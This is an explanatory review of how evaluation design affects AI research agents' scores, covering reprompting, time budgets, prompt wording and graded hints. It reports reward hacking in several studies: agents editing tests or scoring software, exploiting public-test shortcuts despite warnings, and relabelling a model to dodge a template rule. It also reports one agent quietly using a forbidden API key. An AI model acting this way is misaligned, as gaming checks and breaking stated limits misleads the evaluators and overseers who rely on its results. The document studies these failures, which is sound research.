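PostTrainBench is meant to measure agents working without human interaction, but the reprompted entries involve a human. A sceptic could say that 28.22 is the score of GPT-5.4 plus a supervisor. The supervisor noticed that the agent had stopped too soon, and knowing when work is unfinished is part of being a good researcher.

How much this matters depends on what the person contributed. Under the leaderboard's definition, the person steps in every time the agent stops before the time budget expires. This requires no opinion about the quality of the model or what to try next, and a few lines of code could do it, as IterativeAgent's scaffold did. If the person instead read the results and typed "continue" only when they looked weak, the agent would be receiving a judgement on its work. The agent still learns from a mechanical "continue" that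 time remains and that the evaluators did not want it to stop, but it gets no guidance on how to train a model.

The higher score is therefore the better measure of what GPT-5.4 can do, since anyone who wanted a good model from it could have typed the same word. The lower score measures what the agent achieves if a user starts it and leaves it alone. An agent that a person or program must keep restarting is less useful for automating research than its best score suggests, though such a program is easy to write.

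Ranking the higher score against other agents is harder to defend. When a company entered results with altered time limits on Terminal-Bench (2025), a test of agents that work at a computer's command line, the maintainers accepted that it had acted in good faith. They still replaced its score with a footnote until it resubmitted, because more time can help an agent. Reprompting is a milder change, since it makes the agent use its time without extending the limit. But the rival agents didn't receive this help, and some of them were also stopping early. Rank and colleagues kept both entries under separate names. GPT-5.4 led for two weeks, until they added Claude Opus 4.7, which took first place with no reprompting label on its entry.

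## What do agents do when they are told how much time is left?

A continuation prompt affects how long an agent works. How the agent uses that time depends partly on whether it knows how much is left. Evaluators can tell it in several ways, some of which leave the agent much more to work out than others.

### Limits, clocks and reminders

The simplest time signal is a limit stated once, in the task description, which leaves all the timekeeping to the agent.

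PostTrainBench adds its timer program. The answer is exact and costs almost nothing to get, but the agent only gets it by asking.

OpenAI's scaffold for PaperBench, which tests whether agents can reproduce machine learning papers, updates the agent on the time limit every five steps, whether or not it asks. Steps are an awkward unit for this because an agent can read five files in under a minute, while a single command that trains a model may run for hours and delay the next reminder until it finishes.

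The British AI Security Institute's Inspect software includes its own version of the benchmark by Starace and colleagues, but omits the time reminders for simplicity. It also sets a default limit of six hours instead of the twelve in OpenAI's runs, caps each run at 100 messages and changes some of the tools. Because of these other differences, comparing scores from the two versions cannot show how the reminders affected performance.

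There is little sign that reminders of the time left helped the models of early 2025 to plan. None of the agents that Starace and colleagues tested worked out a sensible strategy for reproducing a paper in the time available. If those runs included the frequent reminders found in OpenAI's published code, the reminders were not enough to produce such a strategy.

### A fifteen-hour job in a ten-hour budget

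The PostTrainBench run in which Claude Opus 4.5 taught a small Google model to write Python functions shows what a clock leaves out. The timer read 9:59 at the start. When the first training job timed out, the last line of its output showed that it had completed 9,646 of 25,398 training steps in 5 hours, 42 minutes and 54 seconds. That is enough to work out how long the whole job would have taken:

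> 20,574 seconds ÷ 9,646 steps ≈ 2.13 seconds per step
>
> 25,398 steps × 2.13 seconds per step ≈ 54,100 seconds ≈ 15 hours

The agent must have launched the job within about twenty minutes of starting, so it had roughly nine hours and forty minutes left for a job that needed fifteen hours. The timer was accurate throughout, but to use it the agent also needed to estimate how long the job would take. At 2.13 seconds per step, a trial of 100 steps would have taken under four minutes and shown that the job could not finish in time.

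The training program's progress bar included this forecast, with an estimate of another nine hours, but the agent apparently saw it only when the command ended. An agent that runs such a job in the background can get the estimate with almost no extra work by reading the log after five minutes.

Without the timeout, the run would probably have failed. At the same speed, the job would have been about 64% complete when the ten hours ended, with no time left to test the model or copy it into the submission folder.

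The agent recovered well. With 3:57 on the timer, it cut the data to a tenth and went through it once instead of twice, so the new job had about a twentieth of the work of the old one. At the original speed this would have taken around 45 minutes, which left plenty of time to find the configuration file the model needed to load. The model then solved 28.7% of the Python problems, up from none in a quick test at the start.

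With 48 minutes left, the agent trained once more, making two passes through 30,000 examples, and reached 37.3%. At the speed of the first attempt, this run would have taken more than two hours, so training must have become much faster. Rank and colleagues print only a condensed record, which does not show whether the agent had calculated that the run would fit or was taking a chance. The agent had at least already seen a similar run finish on the same machine.

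One run cannot show how common this mistake is, but it does show what an agent has to work out when it gets a time signal. The agent has to estimate how long it will take to do the job and to test and save the result, then check that the total is less than the time left.

### How well agents estimate time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 how long each of 222 tasks would take, then had them do the same tasks in separate runs with no time limit. Sol's forecasts were too high 83% of the time, Astra's 66% and Fable's 63%. The median forecast was 15 minutes for each model, while the median run took 6 minutes for Sol, 10 for Astra and 13 for Fable.

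Forecast errors are given as factors, so forecasting half the true time counts as the same error as forecasting double. Sol's forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 3.8, Astra's by 2.9 and Fable's by 2.6. Astra follows a requested run time best, usually missing it by a factor of only 1.18. It can therefore work for about two hours when asked to, but it is much worse at judging whether a task needs two hours.

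Sol's run-time forecasts were on average about three times too long, but they rose almost in proportion to the true run times. An evaluator, or Sol itself, could therefore remove much of the error by dividing the forecasts by three.

These forecasts cover whole tasks, most of them short, and include the agent's own thinking and typing. They are less useful for predicting how long a training job will run, which depends on the hardware and the data. Opus 4.5, by contrast, underestimated its training job and launched one that was far too long. A research agent may well overestimate how long its own work will take while underestimating how long its computing jobs will run.

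Agents estimate a run's length better after it has finished. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the same three agents how long their finished runs on 23 tasks had taken. Sol was typically within 7% when it had its ordinary record of the run. When the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues, Sol's typical error grew to a factor of 5.4, and the other two agents were off by a factor of about 2.6. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short exam questions. On the remaining tasks, all three agents were off by a factor of between 1.4 and 2. When the agents had a tool that reported elapsed time, their answers were almost exact.

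Agents seem to get their sense of time mainly from traces in the text, and many searched their own records for clock readings. This makes time signals hard to study, because removing the timer does not remove the information unless evaluators also remove the timestamps. Some agents may also look for time information outside the task. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation of agents, believed to come from OpenAI's internal runs, that used an external "heartbeat" to try to find out when their runs would end.

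An agent with access to a clock may not check it in time. Asked to spend 75 seconds on a hard exam question, Fable thought for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, which it said it was doing "so I can pace this against the 1.25-minute window you asked for". It answered after fifteen minutes. On another question, it had the answer after about 20 seconds, then kept calling the clock until the 75 seconds had passed.

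### Two research questions and a visible budget

Kirgis and colleagues carried out the longest runs with a live view of the budget, as part of a project called CRUX. In their method, which they call a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of a finished but unpublished paper, and the paper's authors then review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

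They ran two of these, both on papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. One question was whether researchers can break a language model's persona (its stable patterns of behaviour) into traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other task was to create an alarm that warns when TabPFN, a type of model for tables of data, has become less accurate on new data.

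Both agents were Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. The researchers gave them five days and later extended the deadline to six. The agents could check the time, their $3,000 of model credit and their GPU allowance at any moment, and according to the logs they did so often. The researchers also encouraged them to use whatever remained.

The researchers had added the 48-hour gate, an exploration period before writing, because agents in pilot runs committed to an approach too quickly. The gate did not solve the problem. The personas agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration to test three methods, but it quickly tested one, saw some basic positive results, dropped the other two and ended its exploration after five hours.

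The TabPFN agent considered and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, based on small experiments with artificial data. It then decided to argue that no such alarm was possible. It never went back to look for a better approach, though more than 100 hours remained. A gate on writing cannot stop an agent from deciding early, and a second agent could also lift this gate ahead of time. The researchers report that both agents acknowledged the rules on exploration time at the start and later ignored them.

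As the five-day deadline approached, both agents had submitted drafts. Their own reviewing agent rated each a "Weak Reject", and both listed what they would do with more time, so the researchers gave them another 24 hours. The personas agent spent nine of those hours testing a new method on three GPUs. When the method failed, the agent recorded the failure and stopped. With two hours left, the TabPFN agent submitted a final draft that its reviewer had again rated a "Weak Reject".

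By the end, the personas agent had used just over a third of its $3,000 and the TabPFN agent about 40%. The papers' authors rejected both submissions, giving the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1, the lowest possible score. They mainly objected to hand-picked or artificial data, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and unclear writing. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that none could work.

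The agents did the engineering well. They rented and repaired machines, ran hundreds of experiments and carried out literature reviews that impressed both reviewers, all without human help on the research itself.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents don't understand how much they can do in an hour because their training data describes people, who cannot reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon. The high forecasts in AgentTime fit this explanation. An agent with this misconception would finish its plan early and think the work was complete, but the personas agent instead dropped two of its three methods. Poor judgement about what the research needed explains that better than a poor sense of time does, and the researchers doubt that more hours or money would have changed the outcome.

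The reasoning setting also affected how long the model worked. In the pilot runs on the same two questions, Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning submitted poor papers within a few days. With extra-high reasoning, it kept working until much closer to the deadline and wrote better papers.

### Too little spending, then too much

To check whether OpenClaw was holding the agents back, the researchers repeated the TabPFN question using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with the same time and money. Whenever the agent stopped with budget left, another copy of Sol reviewed the paper, and a loop around the scaffold sent the agent back to work with the review.

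Sol spent all $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It spent nearly three times as fast as the rate of about $500 a day that would have made the money last six days. Most of the money went on trying out hypotheses. Sol began larger experiments on a promising one only after using up most of its credit, and the few hundred dollars left for writing covered only a couple of drafts. The paper had badly formatted figures, no appendices and no new contribution, though it did use a real dataset, while the earlier agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to data.

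Opus 4.8 left most of its money unspent, and Sol ran out of money with most of its time left. Both agents matched their spending poorly to the work, although the loop around Sol probably made it spend faster by sending it back to work.

The sample is only five runs on two questions, and two of those runs were the pilots. A bug in OpenClaw forced the TabPFN agent's session to restart fourteen times and the personas agent's five times, and the agents lost some of their context with each restart. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the restarts mattered, since the two papers were about equally poor.

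A more serious limitation for judging time signals is that no agent worked on the same question without seeing its budgets. The runs show that a live display is not enough to make an agent manage a six-day project well, but whether the display helped is unknown, because an agent without one might have done even worse.

### Telling the agent what a shrinking budget means

Evaluators can also write down what the agent should do as its budget runs out. Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaLab*, describe a system built at the bank Morgan Stanley in which one agent, the Strategist, proposes machine learning experiments and other agents carry them out. Each campaign has a budget of 50 experiments. The Strategist receives the number left, and its instructions change with that number:

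| Experiments left | What the Strategist should do |
|---|---|
| More than 20 | Explore freely, with varied designs and settings |
| 10 to 20 | Focus on the directions that look promising so far |
| 5 to 10 | Propose only high-confidence refinements of the best results |
| Fewer than 5 | Propose only what strong evidence suggests will beat the best result |
| 0 | Stop, summarize the findings and recommend next steps |

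These rules spare the agent from deciding what a remaining budget implies, and they measure the budget in experiments, which a language model can count. The drawback is that a ten-minute experiment uses as much of the budget as one that runs all night.

Nobody has measured what the rules contribute. On a task of training a small language model from scratch, AlphaLab with GPT-5.2 reached an error of 0.970 (lower is better), while a simple loop in the style of Autoresearch reached 1.020 with the same model and number of attempts. But AlphaLab differs from that loop in many other ways, such as studying the data first and keeping a shared file of lessons called the playbook.

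Hogan and colleagues tested some of these parts by removing them. Without the initial study of the data, the error rose to 1.091. Without the playbook it was 0.994, which matched the average of five runs of the full system. Those runs ranged from 0.964 to 1.020, so removing the playbook made no detectable difference. The effect of the budget rules might be just as small, and detecting it would take many campaigns at roughly $150 each in model fees alone.

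There is some evidence that the rules did not keep the search broad. The Strategist had instructions to explore freely for the first 30 experiments, but the system still tended to settle too early, much as the personas agent did under its 48-hour gate. The AlphaLab paper lists premature convergence among the system's main limitations and says that it needs an explicit budget for diversity.

The agents in AlphaLab handled one kind of time limit well. On the language model task, each experiment had 20 minutes of training time, and the agents wrote down how fast each model trained. GPT-5.2 noted in the playbook that compiling the code before training used too much of the 20 minutes and was best switched off. Claude Opus 4.6 found that a model with ten layers trained about 3% faster per step than one with twelve, and that the gain added up over the 20 minutes. Its best result came from the ten-layer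 design. Because the agents ran many experiments under the same short limit, they had measurements of speed on the same hardware, which Opus 4.5 lacked when it launched its fifteen-hour job.

### Experiments that vary the signal

The clearest evidence that a time signal can change behaviour comes from a much shorter task. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), two language models negotiate the terms of a job offer and must agree within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The researchers assume a speaking rate of 150 words a minute, so a 75-word message takes 30 seconds and the shortest deadline allows the two models about 600 words in total. In one condition, the models see the time remaining at every turn.

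Showing agents the remaining time often improved their results substantially. With a limit in turns instead of seconds, they almost always reached a deal, which suggests that they could plan around a limit but had trouble keeping track of time. An agent can count the turns in its context, but to know how many seconds have passed, it would have to convert every message into speaking time. It doesn't need to do this when it is shown the time left.

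Negotiation is a favourable case because the model should obviously stop bargaining and accept an offer as the deadline approaches. A research agent with three hours left has to decide whether to start another training run, and knowing the remaining time does not settle most of that decision.

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) applies the same idea to tool calls, such as web searches. Its small add-on, Budget Tracker, shows the agent before each step how many calls of each type it has used and how many it has left. The paper concludes that budget awareness lets agents make good use of a larger allowance. However, Budget Tracker also begins with a short guide that recommends how to use tools at different budget levels, and every update includes an instruction to make the best use of the available resources. This makes it closer to AlphaLab's rules than to PostTrainBench's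 timer, and a gain could come from the count, the advice or both.

Other work gives reasons to doubt that telling agents the time is enough. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tests whether agents account for elapsed time when deciding to use a tool. For example, an agent may need to repeat an earlier search because the answer could have changed. According to Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, agents still get this wrong when they have timestamps, so the problem is that they fail to see that the time matters, rather than that they don't know it.

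### Haste

A time signal could also make an agent hurry and cut short an experiment that it had time to finish. The evidence on this is thin. The closest study, *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), finds that language models can relate the amount of text they have processed to the time that has passed, though some do this better than others. It also measures how the length and accuracy of models' answers change when they are told to answer quickly. This tests only single answers, and a model that writes a shorter reply when asked to hurry may behave differently with four hours left in a research project.

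The shadow evaluations offer no clear case of time pressure affecting agents either. Kirgis and colleagues write that their agents rushed through the initial exploration, but the agents could see that they had more than 100 hours left, so time pressure is an unlikely cause.

Developers have also described models that hurry to finish when they believe their context window, the amount of text they can take in at once, is nearly full. These accounts are anecdotal, and no controlled experiments on research agents have tested them. Most current scaffolds compress the text when the context fills up, so the agent can carry on working. Telling the agent this might be enough to stop it from rushing.

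## How much can the wording of instructions change a score?

Evaluators can reorder, shorten or rephrase the rules in an agent's instructions, or begin with "You are an expert machine learning engineer", without changing the task. Unlike a time signal, these changes give the agent no new information, but they can still change its score by affecting how well it works and whether it cheats. Few experiments on machine learning research vary only the wording, and the best of them are about cheating. Most of the evidence on how wording affects skill comes from related kinds of task.

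### Rewordings that keep the meaning

*HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) uses agents as stand-ins for the participants in psychology experiments. It compared three versions of the same instructions, which differed in role description ("You are participating" or "Imagine you are a person"), layout and phrasing. Scores changed by up to 8.8 percentage points between versions, while changes to the agent's design shifted them by more than 32. The paper calls the 8.8-point difference negligible, and some of it may be due to chance. A difference of that size could matter a great deal on PostTrainBench, where 8.3 points separated first place from twelfth.

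*AlienBench* (2026), which scores the novelty of models' descriptions of alien life, tested five rewordings of its prompt. Mistral Large 4's average score changed the most, from 5.16 with the original prompt to between 5.27 and 7.97 with the rewordings, so an evaluator who used only the original would have reported the model's lowest average.

Changing the wording of instructions is most likely to reorder models with similar scores. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which measures whether AI assistants support users' control over their own decisions, tested nine models under four system-prompt conditions. The top models stayed on top, but those in the middle swapped places. Two of the prompts were designed to push models in opposite directions, so this was a harsher test than rewording the same instructions.

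There is less evidence on the order and length of instructions. *EnterpriseBench* (2026) reordered or shortened the prompts for the models playing the interviewer and the judge in a test of business consulting, and the overall score changed by at most 1.45%. This shows that the grading was stable, but the experiment did not test how sensitive the agent is to changes in its instructions.

Wording can affect an agent's behavior more than its score. *Read and Ignore* (2026) let agents decide what to do in public-service scenarios. Rewordings with the same meaning cut one model's probing of its boundaries from about three turns per run to almost none. In an education scenario, Alibaba's Qwen wrote that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, in none with one rewording and in all with another. Each version had only ten runs, but chance is very unlikely to produce a swing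 from none to all. Even so, each model's general type of outcome stayed the same under every rewording.

### Role descriptions and working advice

The closest test to machine learning research is *Proof of Time*, in which agents judge research ideas. For example, they predict which of four papers will collect the most citations, using an offline folder of older evidence. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent loop with and without a page-long system prompt. The prompt gave the agent a name and a role ("a powerful agentic AI assistant") and told it to work offline, keep its replies short and begin by restating the goal and its planned steps. It contained nothing about what makes a paper successful.

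Claude models tended to do better with this prompt, and GPT models did about the same or slightly worse. Gemini models gave mixed results, even though Ye and colleagues had adapted the prompt from one for a Google agent. They describe the pattern only in general terms, so it is hard to judge how much of it is chance. It resembles the result on PaperBench, where o1 scored higher with IterativeAgent's prompts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower.

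Instructions can also lower a score by discouraging an agent from answering. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, studied agent logs from AssistantBench, a web research test that tells agents not to guess. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, gave no answer even when they had found the right information, because they were unsure it was enough.

In the same test, agents are supposed to return a blank if they cannot find the answer, but the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer and record the failure in a separate field. Some models therefore wrote their reasons for abstaining in place of an answer, which lowered their accuracy. Neither loss reflects how well the models search the web.

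### Rules against cheating

The largest measured effects of wording are on cheating. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* by having a model alter the automatic tests of ordinary programming tasks to contradict the written description, for example by changing an expected answer from 2 to 3. An agent can then pass only by cheating, perhaps by editing the tests or by writing code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer.

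One study compared four sets of instructions on 103 short programming problems whose tests contradicted their descriptions. All four forbade changing the tests. The loosest asked the model to follow the description and pass every test, which was impossible. Dropping the demand to pass the tests made little difference, and GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on more than 85% of the problems. The strictest version told the model to stop if it found a flawed test, explain the flaw and not bend the code to pass. With that version, GPT-5's cheating fell from 92% to 1%, and o3's fell to 33%. On the original problems, with correct tests, the models' scores did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, among the four versions.

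The effect was much smaller on tasks from real software projects. Replacing the strict instructions with looser ones raised GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. Letting agents end the run by flagging the task for a human had a larger effect. With that option, GPT-5 cheated on 9% of the tasks and o3's rate fell from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed much less.

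*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparable experiment on machine learning. Its agents repeatedly improve a program that makes predictions from a table of synthetic data, checking it against a public test set. The researchers then score the program on data the agent never saw. Each of the three tasks contains a shortcut that raises only the public score. In one, the rows belong to groups, such as users or devices, that appear in both the training data and the public test set. The agent can look up a group's usual value instead of predicting it, but this fails on the unseen data, which contains new groups.

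Half the runs used the ordinary instructions, and half used those instructions plus a rule warning against such shortcuts. Seven agents each did 90 runs per version. The rule reduced cheating from 60.2% to 54.0% of runs, a drop of 6.2 points with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 9.5. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop, falling from 62% to 38%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's cheating rose from 51% to 59% with the rule.

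The ordinary instructions asked for the lowest error on the public test and did not ban looking up groups in the training data, so it is debatable whether using the shortcut under them was cheating. The 54% is more worrying because those agents had read an explicit warning. Ignorance doesn't explain the shortcut's use either, since in runs that both judges marked as cheating, six of the seven agents nearly always showed that they had noticed it.

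The strict wording in ImpossibleBench may have worked better because it gave the model an acceptable way to finish without passing. In BaitBench, an agent that obeyed the rule had to accept a worse score and keep working. The two studies also used different models, and nobody has tested this explanation.

### How PostTrainBench's rules failed

Rank and colleagues first used simpler prompts than the ones they published. Under those prompts, an OpenAI agent in Codex altered the scoring software to inflate its results, and Claude downloaded a model already trained as an assistant instead of training the base model. The researchers then changed the prompts and added the automatic check for cheating. They give no cheating rates for the early prompts, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

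Prasad and colleagues tried the reverse in a pilot, deleting the four PostTrainBench rules that forbid specific cheats. Four of five runs then cheated, and one scored 99.4% on the test of writing Python functions. None of the four runs with the rules in place cheated. The comparison is rough because the two sets of runs differed in time budgets and in the models being trained. Without the rules, an agent asked only to maximize performance might also think that training on the test questions is allowed.

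The final rules had gaps too. One rule prohibits training on test data, but the public copy of BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, stores its test questions in a section labelled "train". GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on them by mistake. Naming that section in the rules would probably have prevented some of these cases.

Another rule prohibits changing the templates that set the format of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro had trained a model in the wrong format, so it relabelled the model as a different type, which made the scoring script choose another template. It followed the rule as worded and mentioned the workaround in its final message.

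During a run on creative writing, GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke a ban on using OpenAI's API, the paid service through which programs call the company's models. The agent's computer held a key to the service because some of the benchmarks need a model as a judge. Rank and colleagues had added a note to the scoring script saying that agents could not use the API for anything else. The agent noted the ban about two and a half hours in and turned to public datasets instead, but its next attempts at training produced garbled text. Around the seventh hour it considered using the API to write 200 to 500 examples, then ran a script to do so without mentioning the ban.

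If the ban had dropped out of the agent's context, as Rank and colleagues suspect, better phrasing would not have helped, but repeating the rule after each compression might have. The agent may instead have remembered the rule and become more willing to break it, and the published extract does not show which happened. A key that works only inside the scoring script would avoid the problem altogether. When Zhong and colleagues tried another technical barrier, hiding the tests from their agents, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the ordinary tasks.

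### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose an evaluator adds a role description to PostTrainBench's instructions and the agent's score rises by 3 points. The score would have changed somewhat anyway. Over three runs, each covering all 28 tasks, GPT-5.2's overall score had a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If σ is that standard deviation and each wording gets n runs, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

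> standard error = σ × √(2 / n)

With three runs per wording, the standard error of the difference is 2.4 × √(2/3), or about 2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends nearly 4 points to either side of the measured difference, so a gain of 3 points could easily be due to chance.

The same reasoning gives the number of runs needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level:

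> n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²
>
> n = 2 × 7.84 × 5.76 / 9 ≈ 10

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, known as power. The evaluator therefore needs about ten runs with the role description and ten without it. Renting graphics processors for the 20 runs would cost up to $16,800 at typical prices, and model fees for Claude Opus 4.6 would add $12,000 to $15,000.

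| Runs per wording | Standard error of the difference | True difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 points | 9.5 points |
| 3 | 2.0 points | 5.5 points |
| 10 | 1.1 points | 3.0 points |
| 30 | 0.6 points | 1.7 points |

A standard deviation based on three runs is very uncertain. Among the ten agents that Rank and colleagues ran three times, the standard deviations range from 0.8 to 4.5 points. Pooling them gives about 2.5, so 2.4 is a reasonable planning figure. For an agent with a true standard deviation of 4.5 points, the evaluator would need about 35 runs per wording.

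Evaluators often compare wordings with one run each because runs are expensive, but such comparisons can detect only very large effects. Two runs of an agent with identical instructions would differ by 3 points or more over a third of the time. An evaluator who tries five equally good wordings once each and keeps the highest-scoring one will, on average, see a score 2.8 points above the agent's true level.

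Measuring cheating rates takes even more runs, because each run gives only a yes or a no. Detecting a fall from 60% to 54% with 80% power takes about 1,000 runs per wording if the runs are independent. Prasad and colleagues could do 630 because their tasks are small and don't need a graphics processor.

Their own pilot had only three runs in each group. They added one line to a version of the PostTrainBench instructions that lacked the four rules, asking the agent to log its experiments. Two of three runs cheated without the line, and none of three cheated with it. But if two of the six runs were going to cheat regardless, both would fall in the same group 40% of the time. In BaitBench, all the agents were told to log their experiments, and more than half the runs cheated anyway. Asking the agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it did not help. Agents cheated in 56.3%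 of runs with that request and 55.6% without it.

### Better designs

Extra runs of the same prompts reduce the role of chance, but they cannot show whether a gain comes from role descriptions in general or from one particular wording. That requires several versions of both the role description and the plain text. This need not take more runs, since five paraphrases run twice each also make ten.

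The analysis should also separate the ranking of models from the level of their scores, as *AlienBench* does. If a new wording adds five points to every score, the ranking stays the same, but the scores can no longer be compared with last year's.

Both versions should run on the same tasks, so that neither gets an easier set, and the confidence interval should reflect how much results vary from task to task. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, which tests a guidance kit for agents that prove things about programs. Their test, KleverBench, has 31 short programs. The agent must write mathematical claims about what each program computes that an automatic checker can prove. Each program appears under three sets of language rules, one of which swaps the meanings of familiar symbols so that, for example, a minus sign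 means addition.

GPT-5.6 Luna made 372 attempts with the kit and 372 without it. The checks accepted 83.9% of its attempts with the kit and 72.6% without, a difference of 11.3 points. To get a 95% interval, Zhai and colleagues drew 31 programs at random from the original 31, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference using all the attempts on each program drawn. They repeated this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results ran from 6.2 to 16.7 points. They resampled whole programs because the twelve attempts on one program are not independent.

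The interval does not show that wording alone caused the gain, because the kit contains knowledge about the solution. It includes procedures that experts wrote after diagnosing failed proofs, such as how to repair a statement that should stay true on every pass through a loop. Some of the gain also came from following the rules of the test. The agent added forbidden material to its answer in 28 attempts without the kit and in none with it. The ordinary instructions did not list everything that was forbidden.

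Zhai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test on the 31 programs with swapped symbols. One group of attempts got only the complete rules, a second also got generic advice about planning and checking, and a third got the rules plus an excerpt from the kit. The advice and the excerpt were each 2,145 tokens long.

| Model | Rules only | Rules and generic advice | Rules and kit excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|
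| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15 of 31 | 15 of 31 | 19 of 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 17 of 31 | 18 of 31 | 16 of 31 |

Of the texts tested here, the generic advice comes closest to adding no knowledge of the solution, and it made almost no difference to either model's score. With the kit, Luna scored 12.9 points higher than with the rules alone. That gain is about as large as the earlier one, but with a single attempt per program the interval runs from −9.7 to 35.5, so the experiment was too small to confirm or refute the earlier result.

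DeepSeek also had a spending limit of ten cents per attempt. It reached the limit in 23 of 31 attempts with the kit excerpt and in 14 with each of the other two sets of instructions. The generic advice was as long as the kit excerpt, so the extra spending probably came from following the kit's procedures, which may have left DeepSeek too little money to finish some proofs.

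## What happens when research agents are given hints in increasing detail?

The agents in the proof-writing test got either a fixed amount of knowledge about the solution or none. Two benchmarks of AI research instead use graded assistance, which means running the same task several times with fixed, increasing amounts of help and reporting a score for each. In both benchmarks, the score often fell from one level of help to the next.

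### Nineteen records to reproduce

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 graphics processors. The model has 124 million parameters, the same as the smallest GPT-2. Training is timed until the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen, falls to 3.28. In mid-2024 this took 45 minutes. Contestants publish the training script behind each record, so there is a public series of scripts, each faster than the one before.

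*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turns this chain into tasks. In each task, the agent receives the script of one record and has to match the speed of the next. By May 2025 there were 21 records, the fastest under three minutes, and so 20 steps between them. The benchmark has 19 tasks because the researchers dropped one step whose speedup came purely from a newer version of PyTorch, the software library the scripts use.

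For each of the 19 tasks, the researchers prepared three hints about what the human record-holder had changed: pseudocode (an informal outline of the new code), a description in ordinary prose, and a mini-paper summarising the change. DeepSeek-R1 drafted the hints, and the researchers checked and corrected them. Agents attempted every task with no hint, with each hint alone, with pseudocode and text together, and with all three. The researchers number the hints from 1 to 3, but a higher number does not simply mean more help, since the pseudocode is closest to what the agent has to write.

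The score is the fraction of speedup recovered:

> fraction of speedup recovered = (old record − agent's time) ÷ (old record − new record)

Suppose the old record is 300 seconds and the next one is 240. An agent whose script takes 270 seconds has saved 30 seconds where the human saved 60, so it scores 0.5, or 50%. An agent that beats the human record scores above 100%, and one that makes the script slower gets a negative score. An agent that returns the original script unchanged scores about zero.

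The overall score is a plain average, so a record that saved ten minutes counts the same as one that saved a few seconds. Luck matters a lot when the improvement is small. If a human record cut the time from 180 seconds to 176, an agent whose unchanged script happened to run two seconds faster would score 50%.

Zhao and colleagues tested four models, each with five search methods. In every method, the model edits the script, the scaffold runs it for up to an hour, and the model reads a summary of the result. The simplest method, flat search, makes separate attempts that each start from the original script, and keeps the best. The others build on earlier attempts, and two of them also try to repair broken ones. The team ran everything three times, for a total of 6,840 runs.

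### What the hints did to the scores

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average. The scores with hints, averaged here over the five search methods, were as follows, in percent:

| Hints | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 41 | 13 | 19 | 13 |
| Text | 20 | 7 | 16 | 9 |
| Mini-paper | 16 | 13 | 18 | 18 |
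| Pseudocode and text | 33 | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| All three | 36 | 34 | 20 | 23 |

OpenAI's o3-mini recovered 40 to 43% with pseudocode, whichever search method it used. The text description helped it only half as much. Its highest score was 46%, with all three hints and one of the five search methods. Pseudocode alone gave 43% with that method, a difference smaller than the spread between repeated runs. With the other four methods, o3-mini scored lower with all three hints than with pseudocode alone, by as much as 16 points in flat search.

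R1 responded in almost the opposite way. It often scored lower with a single hint than with none, but it reached 34% with all three. The hints made little difference to Gemini. Claude's averages depend on a few large successes among many scripts that crashed. When the researchers averaged only the middle half of the runs, both Claude and Gemini scored close to zero.

The clearest attempt to supply missing knowledge concerned the twelfth record. METR (2026) classifies this record as essentially a move to FlexAttention, which made training 30% faster. FlexAttention is a PyTorch tool released in August 2024, possibly after the training data of R1 and o3-mini ended. Zhao and colleagues therefore added the blog post introducing it, with usage examples, to the agents' other hints. Scores on this task were already low, and they fell further, from 10% to 6% for o3-mini and from 9% to 7% for R1, though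 R1's drop could be chance. Since neither model improved with the documentation, not knowing the tool was at most part of the problem.

Zhao and colleagues also tried a harder version of the test, in which o3-mini had all three hints and the best search method but had to build each record on its own earlier script instead of the human one. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup but only 20% of the second, compared with 60% of the second when it started from the human script. It recovered none of the third. One plausible reason is that each hint describes a change to the human script, and the agent was by then working on a different one.

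### Twelve research extensions

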